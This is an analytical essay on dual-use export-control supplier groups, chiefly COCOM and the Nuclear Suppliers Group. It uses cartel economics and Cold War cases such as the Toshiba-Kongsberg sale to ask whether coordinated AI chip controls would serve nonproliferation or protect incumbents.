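# Supplier groups for dual-use technology, and whether AI compute controls modelled on them would be nonproliferation or a cartel

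## What supplier groups are, and what would make one a cartel

A supplier group is an informal club of states that make a sensitive technology and agree on common limits on exporting it. The first modern group, COCOM, dates from 1949, when Western governments began to coordinate what they would withhold from the Soviet bloc. Four groups operate today, one each for nuclear technology, chemical and biological materials, missiles, and conventional arms. They are contentious because much of what they restrict is dual-use technology, meaning goods or know-how with both civilian and military uses. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI credits them with helping to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction, in a backgrounder of June 2026. China and several developing states have complained at the United Nations that the groups unduly restrict exports meant for peaceful purposes, as Brockmann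 and Héau record in *The multilateral export control regimes* (2024).

The argument now extends to compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, together with the chips and data centres that supply it. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and some writers propose that the leading AI states coordinate such limits. A group that did so might keep a dangerous capability from spreading, but it might also protect its members from competitors. Distinguishing these effects requires some knowledge of export law and the economics of cartels.

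### Licences, control lists and the other seller

An export licence is a government's permission to send a given item to a given buyer abroad. Most goods don't need one. Those that do are on a control list, which describes items by technical properties such as a missile's range or a chip's processing power. The exporter of a listed item applies to a licensing office, where officials approve the sale, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. For some items there is a presumption of denial, meaning officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to grant the licence. For others, they allow the sale if the buyer accepts safeguards, meaning inspections or conditions of use.

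Members of a supplier group agree on lists and guidelines by consensus. As Brockmann and Héau explain, these commitments are politically but not legally binding. Each state applies them through its own laws and officials, and the group itself issues no licences. Members also tell one another which licences they have refused. This makes possible a no-undercut rule, under which members promise not to sell a buyer what another member has refused to sell it, at least without consulting that member.

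Such a promise is needed because one seller's refusal achieves little when another will sell. If three countries make the same precision lathe and one refuses a buyer it suspects of building weapons, that country loses the order, but the buyer can go to another supplier and be delayed by only a few weeks. The term for this in American law is foreign availability. Under the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a national security control is "ineffective" when buyers can get comparable items from foreign sources in sufficient quantity. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export licensing, assesses foreign availability and can revise a control if it finds it.

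Competition among sellers also weakens the conditions they attach to sales. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, notes that a buyer with ten possible suppliers can set four against each other in 210 different combinations. Suppliers then compete on how strict they are as well as on price, so one known for strict inspections loses contracts to a more lenient one. Gheorghe's remedy is a group whose members all apply the same rules, refuse to sell the most dangerous items and attach safeguards to the rest. She calls this a supplier cartel but does not mean it as a criticism. In her theory, the great powers create the cartel to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and they have to pressure exporters, who want market share, to comply.

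Supplier groups have always had a commercial purpose too, however. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023), Congress sees two benefits in coordinating with allies. Controlled goods do not become widely available from other sources, and American exporters do not lose sales to foreign competitors who face fewer restrictions. The second benefit is commercial, but wanting to share lost sales fairly is not enough to make a group a cartel. If every member forgoes the same sale, no member's industry gains on another's.

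### What a cartel does

A cartel is a group of sellers that jointly limits supply, divides markets or keeps out entrants for its members' gain. Limiting supply raises prices. Dividing markets by territory or type of customer leaves each buyer with only one seller. Keeping out entrants protects both arrangements, since high prices attract new producers.

Competition law defines "cartel" more narrowly. The definition in a report by the OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy states, covers competitors who fix prices, rig bids, set output quotas or share out markets, but excludes arrangements that national law exempts or requires. A firm that turns away a customer because its government has denied the licence is obeying the law, so a supplier group run by governments falls outside the legal category. Calling such a group a cartel is an economic claim about who gains and at whose expense.

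The gain can come from weakening competitors instead of from higher prices on the restricted good. *Exclusionary Conduct, Effect on Consumers, and the Flawed Profit-Sacrifice Standard* (Salop 2006) separates collusion, in which firms restrict their own output, from exclusion, in which they raise competitors' costs or reduce their revenues. The classic treatment of exclusion is *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman 1983). A firm that sells below cost to ruin a rival loses money now in the hope of profits later, whereas a firm that raises its rival's costs can profit at once, even if the rival stays in business, because a rival with higher costs produces less. The paper's examples include a boycott, in which a large retailer may have induced suppliers to refuse goods to a smaller shop, Klor's, and a mandatory product standard that costs the leading firm almost nothing and shuts others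 out.

Their condition for profit is easy to put in numbers. Let *e* measure how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises, *s* how strongly the smaller rivals expand when it rises, and *m* the leader's share of the market. If the leader holds its own output steady, each extra 1 on the rivals' marginal cost raises the market price by

1 / (1 + *e* / ((1 − *m*) × *s*)).

If *e* is 1, *s* is 2 and *m* is one half, the price rises by 0.5. The leader gains as long as the scheme raises the leader's average cost by less than 0.5. The less willing buyers are to go without, the more profitable the scheme is.

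Export denial can work the same way whenever the refused good is an input to another country's industry. It can work even if the foreign firms survive, as long as they must use worse machines or spend years developing substitutes while firms in the supplying countries can freely buy the best equipment.

### A game that fits both

Whether suppliers keep to a joint restriction depends on what each could earn by breaking it. Suppose each supplier gains 3 a year while all of them hold back. Any one of them can undercut the others and gain 10 once, but the arrangement then collapses and that supplier gains nothing more. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a supplier gives to next year's gain compared with this year's. Holding back is then worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, or 3/(1 − *d*). Suppliers keep to the restriction if this is at least 10, which requires *d* to be at least 0.7.

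The condition becomes harder to meet if a challenger, meaning a state or firm outside the leading group that could come to rival it, learns to make some of the good it has been refused. Joint restraint then brings each supplier only 1 a year, because the challenger has much of what the group meant to deny it. The condition becomes 1/(1 − *d*) of at least 10, so *d* must be at least 0.9. In terms of interest rates, the group could originally survive if its members discounted the future by up to 43 per cent a year, but now they can discount it by no more than 11 per cent.

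The calculation keeps the prize for undercutting at 10, but a challenger with its own factories might pay a defecting supplier less. If the prize shrank in the same proportion as the yearly gain, the threshold would stay at 0.7. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), gives the reason for expecting the threshold to rise. The prospect of future entry does not change the immediate profit from cheating, but it reduces the later profits that a cheat would forfeit. The report also shows why small groups hold together better. When *n* identical firms share a monopoly profit, each compares its share of that profit forever with the whole profit for one period, and the threshold is 1 − 1/*n*. This is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

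Much of this holds for real cartels. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, surveyed the empirical studies and found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and a few survived for decades. The most common causes of failure were the entry of new producers and disputes over how to adjust the agreement, rather than the cheating that had most worried theorists. In the cartels that lasted, members monitored one another through joint sales agencies or regular reports, so they had less need of price wars as punishment. In later work, Levenstein and Suslow found that market interest rates had little effect on whether cartels held, while financial weakness in a member firm mattered a good deal. The nearest equivalent in a supplier group would be a government whose exporters are desperate for orders.

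None of this depends on what the payoff of 3 represents. The game describes a security club if the payoff is the safety each member enjoys because a hostile state goes without a bomb, and a cartel if it is extra profit. Both kinds of group have to agree on a list, watch their members and worry that the buyer will eventually make the good at home. Whether a group lasts or collapses therefore doesn't show which kind it is.

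Whether a supplier group is a cartel depends on where its members' gain comes from. When the group prevents a weapon from being built, the buyer's neighbours are safer too, whether or not they belong to the group, and they would be just as safe if no member had an industry to protect. A cartel profits at the expense of its customers and would-be competitors.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

One rule often produces both kinds of gain. The standard account is *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by Bruce Yandle, an American economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. The title refers to laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they got the trade while the legal sellers were shut.

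Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), argued that lasting regulation of this sort needs both Baptists, who give politicians a moral case to make in public, and bootleggers, who stand to profit and help pay for the politics. But the two groups want different details in the law. A Baptist might well support a ban on Sunday drinking, but a bootlegger would not, because he wants to sell alcohol with less competition. One of Yandle's cases is the American clean air law of 1977, which required costly scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal. This pleased most environmental groups and also the producers of dirty coal, whose product had lost its main disadvantage. More generally, Yandle wrote, limits that are stricter for new plants than for old ones give existing producers a "cartel-like advantage".

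Drink may do all the harm the Baptist says it does, even if bootleggers profit from the closing law. Similarly, a company or ministry profiting from a supplier group's restriction is a reason to investigate whether the group is a cartel, but the terms of the restriction are better evidence.

### Four questions for every case

1. Does the restriction follow the danger of the item or the rivalry of the buyer?
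2. Can a buyer who accepts safeguards obtain the good?
3. Do members give up sales, or redirect them to their own firms?
4. Can an outsider who becomes a producer join?

Export controls traditionally apply to all recipients, according to SIPRI, while trade sanctions target one state or user to change its behaviour. A rule that restricts an item wherever it is going fits the nonproliferation account, while one that restricts it only for the buyer most likely to become a competitor fits the cartel account. This distinction is imperfect, because an item such as a centrifuge is more dangerous in some hands than in others. It is therefore more revealing to compare how a rule treats buyers who behave similarly but differ in how likely they are to become competitors.

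Safeguards distinguish the motives more clearly. A seller who fears misuse has good reason to accept inspections that would reveal it, but inspections don't help a seller who fears competition, because they don't stop the buyer from competing. The most demanding kind Gheorghe describes, full-scope safeguards, covers all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, not only the imported ones. Her cartel will sell reactors on these terms but generally refuses to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can produce the material for a bomb. So a flat refusal does not by itself prove a commercial motive, if the item is dangerous enough and the group offers something else. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, writing in 2015, saw the whole nuclear regime as a mixture of collusion and bargaining. The superpowers colluded to coerce a few states, and could do so only because most of the others complied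 voluntarily as part of a bargain.

Lost sales are easy to misread as proof of good faith, because the country restricting exports may gain more elsewhere than it loses. Salop and Scheffman describe a dominant firm that buys one of its industry's suppliers and then charges its rivals more for the input. The supply business earns less, but the firm's main business gains more than that loss. A country could end up in the same position without anyone planning it, if its chipmakers lost foreign orders while its AI developers gained a lead over foreign developers who could not get the chips. To tell whether the country lost overall, one has to count the effects on both the exporter and its customers at home, and include where the refused goods went instead.

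A security club should want new producers to join, because a producer who sells outside the rules undoes everyone else's restraint. A cartel loses from the new competition and would rather have prevented it. SIPRI notes that India and Mexico, once sceptical of the existing groups, sought and gained membership of one or more of them. China joined the nuclear group and applied to the other three, but those applications stalled over members' concerns about its proliferation record. Admitting new producers does not prove that a group is a security club, since a commercial cartel may also admit a producer too big to exclude. It also matters whether the newcomer may keep making and selling the good on the same terms as the founders.

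### Why AI chips invite the comparison

Data, algorithms and trained models are hard to withhold because they are files that can be copied, but chips are physical objects. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give four reasons why governments can control chips. Large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that consume a great deal of power. Sellers can withhold chips from particular users. Officials can measure and verify computing power. Finally, very few firms make the chips: in early 2024, several critical steps in the supply chain, including chip design and production, had fewer than three suppliers. The paper has an appendix on the similarities between compute and uranium.

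In a repeated game, two or three suppliers can keep up a joint restriction that ten could not, which helps a security club and a cartel equally. Sastry and colleagues observe that the concentration that makes the AI chip supply chain governable also shows how hard it is to compete at the leading edge of chip production. Several of them worked at OpenAI, which depends on these chips. They list the centralisation of power among the risks of governing AI through compute.

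Chips also have more uses in ordinary economic life than most of what the older groups control. A state that cannot buy centrifuges can still run hospitals and banks much as its neighbours do, but without AI chips it may fall behind in both weapons and commerce, and a supplier may welcome both results. According to SIPRI, the United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2018 both to stop China from using American technology to advance its military capabilities and to maintain American technological leadership.

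## COCOM, the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, 1949 to 1994

The founders of COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, agreed on its design in secret talks that ended in November 1949, and it began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. The original members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Eight more countries, including West Germany and Japan, had joined by the end of 1953. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s.

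COCOM had no treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubted that COCOM's members had ever put anything in writing. The office, which advised the US Congress, interviewed officials and executives in several member states and found little interest in a more formal arrangement. German officials thought a formal COCOM would probably collapse, because other members, notably France, would not acknowledge it in public.

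At first, American aid held the group together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's entire trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. An American law of 1951, the Battle Act, threatened to cut off aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods. Washington never carried out the threat, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. COCOM lasted for another 39 years, so fear of losing aid can't explain why its members stayed. In the late 1970s, officials in Bonn, Paris and Tokyo said they would restrict arms sales to communist states even without COCOM, but they complained about its controls on dual-use goods.

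### Lists and exceptions

COCOM kept three lists, for weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods. Members seldom argued about the first two. The industrial list covered dual-use goods such as computers, jet engines and machine tools, and sorted them into three grades by sensitivity. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive goods without the committee's permission. They could sell the middle grade up to a quota. They could sell the least sensitive goods in any quantity, as long as they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

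If a French firm wanted to sell a listed computer to Poland, it applied to its own government, which could request an exception at the committee's weekly meeting. The other members had eighteen days to respond, with extensions, and any one of them could block the request. A government whose request was blocked could still allow the sale by citing its national interest, but members did this only about a dozen times in thirty years.

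Buyers offered safeguards in return, signing statements of what the goods were for and promising not to pass them on. But Western governments had little means of checking these assurances. One American official told the Office of Technology Assessment that the letters might not achieve much but "it makes us feel good" to receive them.

The office's figures for the mid-1970s show how often members used the procedure. The last columns omit requests that applicants withdrew or that the committee had not yet decided.

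| Year | Requests | From the United States | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 1,243 | 12 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 1,646 | 22 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 884 | 36 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 836 | 31 |

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025) reports thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s, though on these figures "more than a thousand" would be closer. The value of exceptions rose steeply, from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and most of it was for computers. Some exceptions now look unwise. The Nixon administration let the American company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, and the machines probably improved the guidance of Soviet ballistic missiles.

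The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 ended this. COCOM's members agreed to propose no more exceptions for the Soviet Union while the occupation lasted. A Soviet buyer who offered the same end-use letter in 1978 and 1980 would have got different answers, so safeguards could secure a sale only when relations were good.

### The harsher embargo on China

During the Korean War, COCOM's members set up a separate China Committee, ChinCom, to run an embargo against the Chinese and North Koreans. For a time Chinese buyers faced tighter limits than Soviet ones, even though the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb and China did not. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, attribute the difference to purpose, since COCOM was preparing for a long competition with another superpower while ChinCom was punishing China for fighting in Korea. In 1957 the members dropped the extra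 restrictions and applied the same controls to China as to the Soviet Union.

*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) records that in 1983 the Commerce Department moved China into a more favourable licensing group, which made it easier for Chinese buyers to get American computers, microcircuits and equipment for making and testing electronics. Three decades earlier, advanced goods had been harder to buy in Beijing than in Moscow, but now they were easier to buy there. The controls changed as China's relations with the West changed, and China was not a commercial threat to Western industry at either date.

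### Why the controls grew

The first of three lessons Lind and Mastanduno draw from COCOM is that an embargo tends to expand, which makes it harder to enforce and tempts members to defect. The number of entries on the COCOM list does not support this. By one estimate, the list had 86 items in November 1949 and 285 in January 1952, at the height of the Korean War, but only 149 in 1976. However, the number of entries is a poor measure of the embargo's scope, since one entry may cover a single machine and another a whole branch of industry. The United States also kept its own, longer list, which according to Wrubel had 214 categories in the late 1980s, only 124 of which matched COCOM's.

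Lind and Mastanduno give three reasons for the expansion. Armies depend on civilian industry, so it was hard to say where military goods ended. Washington also used export controls to punish or reward Soviet behaviour, from the trial of a dissident to arms control talks. And members of Congress publicised any Western goods that turned up in Soviet hands, such as the army trucks in Afghanistan built in a factory with Western equipment, so officials learned that it was safer to restrict too much. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that, as *The Economist* pointed out, anyone could buy in a thousand places.

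The most influential case for wider controls came in 1976 from a Pentagon task force chaired by J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, an American chipmaker. In what became known as the Bucy Report, the task force argued that the United States should worry less about finished products and more about the know-how needed to design and manufacture them. It wanted controls to focus on detailed design and manufacturing instructions, "keystone" equipment for making and testing goods, and products that came with sophisticated information about their use. *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) describes the aim as preserving lead time, the number of years by which American technology was ahead. The task force did not expect to stop Soviet progress altogether.

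There are good reasons to focus controls on know-how, since a country that learns to make computers can go on equipping its forces for years, while one that buys a computer has only that computer. But know-how is even harder than hardware to divide into civilian and military kinds. The Bucy Report favoured controls on computers for ordinary commercial use because widespread use would improve the "cultural preparedness" of the Soviets to exploit advanced technology, reasoning that could extend to almost any modern product.

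Congress wrote the report's recommendations into the Export Administration Act of 1979, and the Pentagon drew up a list of militarily critical technologies that eventually ran to about 800 pages. COCOM's other members were unenthusiastic. Their laws let them control the sale of equipment but not, they said, of knowledge, and most European officials doubted that anyone could separate a technology from the product.

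### How far the embargo held the Soviet Union back

In a 1981 study of Soviet purchases of Western technology, the economist Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it delayed Soviet progress. Lind and Mastanduno, who call the study authoritative, also cite Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control work. In 1978 Mountain estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years.

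More detailed evidence came from a Soviet source code-named Farewell, who worked in Directorate T, the KGB section that acquired foreign technology. He gave French intelligence the Soviet shopping list for 1979 to 1981. According to Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, the list named the targets and the roubles set aside for each. The Office of the Secretary of Defense drew on these documents in its 1985 white paper, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

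Other official estimates are hard to reconcile with this one. The CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* contains a 1983 judgment that Soviet military technology was generally about five years behind the West's, and up to fifteen years behind the United States in some areas of computing. In 1986, the CIA put the Soviet lag in semiconductors at eight to nine years. The figures may differ because they measure different things, such as a laboratory chip, a production line or a weapon in service. Mountain's estimate and the Farewell calculation also came from the department pressing for tight controls.

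The size of the gap does not show what caused it. To work that out, one would need to know how far behind Soviet industry would have been with free access to Western goods. The Farewell calculation comes closest, since it ties the narrowing of the lead to Soviet acquisitions, but it measures what got through the embargo and is little guide to what the embargo stopped. Merton recounts in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* that the CIA, in a 1986 report, judged export controls only "possibly" a factor in the semiconductor gap and put more of the blame on Soviet management. Levin and colleagues add that even studies designed to find an effect of American controls found no substantial evidence of a large one.

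Lind and Mastanduno's second lesson is that COCOM did not keep key technologies out of Soviet hands. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were stealing or buying technology around the world, and American and West German firms had helped build the most advanced Soviet chip factory. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the main obstacle was the country's inability to absorb what it obtained. Soviet managers had quotas to meet, and installing an unfamiliar machine put the quota at risk. At one chemical plant the managers made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns anticlockwise. Merton reports that years after Xerox sold the Soviets 4,000 photocopiers, a survey found that 85 per cent of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand.

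It is puzzling that Moscow went to such lengths to get Western technology if Soviet industry could make so little use of it. Merton suggests that Soviet lobbying against the controls may be the best indirect evidence that they worked. Yet Galeev and Sastry found that a truck factory, several military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee would all bid against one another for the same IBM computer. Such demand is better evidence of how the Soviet bureaucracy worked than of military need.

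The absorption argument is also weaker for the armed forces than for the civilian economy. Lind and Mastanduno concede that the Soviet military, which had first call on money and talent, was reasonably good at innovation. A declassified CIA paper describes how Moscow acquired thousands of pieces of Western microelectronic equipment in the late 1970s and used them to build a modern microelectronics industry. Hanson's "probably" therefore seems about right. The embargo delayed some military programmes, but nobody has shown by how much, and Soviet industry would most likely have lagged even without it.

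### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

COCOM's best-known failure began when a spy ring led by John Walker, which leaked US Navy secrets, told the Soviets that American forces could track Soviet submarines by propeller noise. To make quieter propellers, the Soviets needed better milling machines than their own industry produced.

Early in 1980 a Soviet trade organisation, Tekmashimport, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki took the request to Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Toshiba Machine had turned down such requests before but, according to Lind and Mastanduno, changed its mind after learning that French firms were already selling the Soviets similar machines in breach of COCOM's rules. By then Toshiba Machine was losing orders by refusing, and its refusal wasn't keeping the technology out of Soviet shipyards.

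In Wrubel's account, the parties signed five contracts in 1981. Toshiba Machine would supply four large milling machines through its usual export broker, C. Itoh, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, would supply the computers that guided them. The machines could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once, which made them useful for making propellers. On the licence applications, the companies described them as two-axis machines, which were within COCOM's limits, and named a civilian customer in Leningrad. Inspectors at the Japanese trade ministry asked no questions. Engineers from Japan and Norway made six trips to install the machines. In 1984 Toshiba exported four more propeller-making machines, each with five axes.

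No Western intelligence service seems to have noticed the sale until 1985. According to Japanese officials, the head of Wako Koeki's Moscow office threatened to reveal it unless someone paid him, and wrote to COCOM when nobody did. Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from a series of clues. Newspapers first reported the sale in April 1987.

Norway closed Kongsberg's trading arm and charged its manager with giving false information. Japanese police arrested two employees of Toshiba Machine, and the chairman and president of its parent company resigned. The Japanese government barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year. Both governments hired more licensing staff and toughened their laws. Members of the US Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, and in 1988 Congress passed sanctions against the companies.

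One Pentagon official estimated that the sale had saved the Soviets seven to ten years of propeller development and would cost the United States $25–30 billion in new anti-submarine work. The cost figure is somewhat doubtful, because Merton traces the $30 billion to an exaggerated claim that the United States would have to replace its whole fleet of nuclear submarines. By June 1987 American officials also believed that the Soviets were using the five-axis machines for submarines and the famous nine-axis ones for aircraft carriers. The machines were surely valuable, but no one has reliably measured the damage.

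The French role received much less attention. A report by Toshiba's own investigators, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, named the French firm Forest Line as possibly the first to sell such machines to the Soviets. Toshiba was fighting to keep $2.3 billion of American sales at the time and had a strong motive to blame others. But Norwegian police independently found that Forest Line and several other European companies had been diverting technology to the Soviets since the 1970s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probing Illegal Exports to Soviet Union*. The French government had said that its machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that COCOM "did not work very well".

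Galeev and Sastry think the unusually harsh American response was partly due to fear of Japanese competition, and Wallerstein and Snyder also mention rising anti-Japanese feeling in Congress. But the false papers made the offence unusually blatant, so commercial resentment may not have been the main cause.

### The pipeline dispute of 1982

In December 1981 the communist government of Poland declared martial law. The Reagan administration blamed Moscow and restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a gas pipeline to Western Europe with European help. It then extended these restrictions to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American parts. This was extraterritorial control, a state's claim to license goods made abroad because they contain its technology or were made with it. The administration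 acted under the foreign policy provisions of American export law, without a COCOM decision.

The pipeline's European backers were furious. Britain was already losing jobs, and its prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." Britain and France passed blocking statutes, which forbade companies on their territory to obey the American order, so a British manufacturer with a Soviet contract could not obey both American and British law. European governments told their firms to deliver, and the embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

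It did not help that American farmers were selling grain to the Soviets. Carter had restricted those sales after the invasion of Afghanistan, but Reagan lifted the restriction under political pressure at home. Some European officials had argued for years that embargoing wheat would work better than embargoing technology, since the Soviets could always build machines of some sort but could do nothing about a bad harvest.

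Lind and Mastanduno use the pipeline dispute to illustrate a third lesson, that embargoes cause quarrels among the countries that run them. They consider COCOM's conditions much better than those for restricting trade with China today, because its members were military allies that did at most a tenth of their trade with the Warsaw Pact. According to Wallerstein and Snyder, the dispute left the other members suspicious of American motives and often unable to distinguish Washington's own foreign policy from COCOM's agreed purposes. They add that none of these members afterwards agreed to license re-exports as the United States did, and that foreign buyers began to look for parts and whole systems with no American content to avoid being subject to American law.

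### Commercial motives

The allies had suspected for years that the United States used COCOM to help its own companies. Labbé and van Ham found in *West European Approach towards COCOM* that Western Europeans were united in objecting to its alleged use for protectionism. French officials described to the Office of Technology Assessment how a member might use it this way. "I shall prevent you from selling it until I acquire the product too," one said. A member without a product would object to another member's sale, then drop the objection once its own industry had caught up.

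Europeans also pointed to particular deals. In 1973 a West German company, Kraftwerk Union, agreed on economic terms for a $600 million nuclear plant in the Soviet city of Kaliningrad. The United States and Britain objected in COCOM because the Soviets did not accept international inspection of their nuclear facilities. The West German government abandoned the project in 1976, officially because it could not agree with the Soviets on supplying electricity to West Berlin. Many people noticed that Westinghouse, an American competitor, was reportedly interested in the same order. But one would also expect a government worried about nuclear weapons to demand inspections before a reactor was sold.

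The figures for exceptions give the suspicion some support. From 1974 to 1977 COCOM refused 101 requests, none of them American. In 1977 the United States objected to 30 of the 31 requests that failed. But American agencies screened out their own exporters' weakest requests before sending the rest to Paris, which may explain why none was refused. The refusals were also only about 3 per cent of the requests from other members.

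Delay was probably a bigger nuisance than refusal, since a customer might not wait. When American congressional auditors examined 76 requests from 1977, they found that the United States held up more of them than other members did, and for longer. The American delegation often could not say why, and some officials in Washington did not know about the deadlines. The same process added an average of 40 days to most American exporters' own cases. This looks more like a slow bureaucracy than a plan to steal orders, though a German firm could still have lost a contract because of the delays.

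The Americans replied that their allies profited from American strictness. In 1976 an American firm, the Cyril Bath Company, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington refused, then relented when it found that such presses were available from France. COCOM turned the company down anyway, because the French had never admitted to selling theirs. Two years later President Carter refused to let the American firm Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. He reversed the decision in 1979, but a French company got the contract.

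A consultant to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, estimated that export controls cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in 1985, including sales lost in both the West and the Soviet bloc. A cartel run for the benefit of American exporters would not usually cost them so much or send their orders to competitors. The allies had a better case against American re-export licensing. French firms that relied on American components needed Washington's permission to sell, so American officials could delay exports by competitors of American firms, whether or not they meant to.

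### A military rival with few exports

The Soviet Union was a weak commercial competitor. It rarely exported its computers, even to the rest of the Eastern bloc, according to Galeev and Sastry. Soviet computer makers had hardly any customers in the markets where Western firms made their money, so raising Soviet costs would have gained those firms little. Any commercial advantage COCOM offered was over other members, which is why the accusations of protectionism came from Paris and Bonn.

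COCOM suggests that military rivalry can be enough to sustain an embargo for decades but sets no obvious limit on it. At moments of high tension, American officials wanted to weaken the whole Soviet "war economy". In 1962 Congress extended the export law to goods that might add to the "military or economic potential" of hostile nations. Once a government counts economic strength as a military threat, it can refuse a rival almost anything on security grounds, including the goods that a cartel would want to withhold. The European members accepted the need to deny the Soviets weapons but never accepted this wider aim.

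Membership followed political alignment as well. Japan joined in 1953 and remained a member as it became a formidable competitor in electronics. Neutral Sweden and Switzerland, which made some of the listed goods, chose to stay outside and cooperated informally. The Soviet Union could not have joined by becoming a better producer. COCOM disbanded in 1994, after the Cold War, and Russia joined its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

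## The Nuclear Suppliers Group

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device beneath the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful test. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had sold to India in the 1950s and that used heavy water from the United States. Indian engineers had extracted the plutonium using American technology. India had bought all of this openly from governments that thought they were helping it do research and generate electricity.

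A year later, officials from seven exporting countries began to meet secretly in London. They came from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. Their club became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which had 48 member governments by 2025.

The United States and the Soviet Union were partners in the new group, even though COCOM was still restricting Western sales to the Soviet Union. Two of the other founders, France and West Germany, were American allies with nuclear plants to sell, and Gheorghe recounts that they opposed joining until the superpowers pressured them. France's president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, feared that the group would threaten his country's standing as a leading nuclear supplier.

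Neither superpower wanted its own allies to have nuclear weapons. In March 1967 Romania's prime minister told Soviet leaders that his country did not intend to build them because it lacked the ability, but probably would if it could. That December, the Soviet Union offered Romania a power reactor on condition that it buy Soviet fuel and return it after use. The United States soon faced a similar problem with South Korea. American and Soviet officials kept cooperating on nuclear exports through the invasion of Afghanistan and the pipeline dispute, although the Nuclear Suppliers Group held no full meetings between 1978 and 1991.

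### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The group's rules build on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, the five states that tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep them for now but must negotiate towards disarmament. Every other party promises never to acquire them and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV gives all parties an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

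Article III.2 sets a condition on that exchange. Parties may not supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, to any state not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under safeguards. The treaty does not define such equipment, so from 1971 to 1974 fifteen exporters, now known as the Zangger Committee, met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on a definition. They produced the "trigger list", so called because selling anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. According to the committee's history in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), its members also wanted to meet their obligations "on a basis of fair commercial competition". The committee still exists, with 39 members, and last amended its list in November 2025.

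France, a major exporter, stayed out of the NPT until 1992 and had no seat on the committee, but the London group included it. The committee's rules also required too little inspection in countries outside the treaty, covering only the imported equipment and the material that passed through it. Such a country could import a reactor, open it to inspectors, learn how it worked and build another one that nobody inspected.

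### The two sets of guidelines

The NSG adopted its first guidelines in January 1976 and published them two years later. They cover goods made specially for nuclear use. Members require safeguards on these goods and promise restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can produce material for a bomb. Enrichment raises the proportion of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. A reactor on its own is less dangerous because the plutonium it makes stays in the used fuel until someone reprocesses it.

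The second set dates from 1992. Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found that it had been running a secret weapons programme with foreign help. Much of the programme's equipment had ordinary industrial uses and was not on the trigger list. The NSG responded with a separate list of dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools and high-strength materials.

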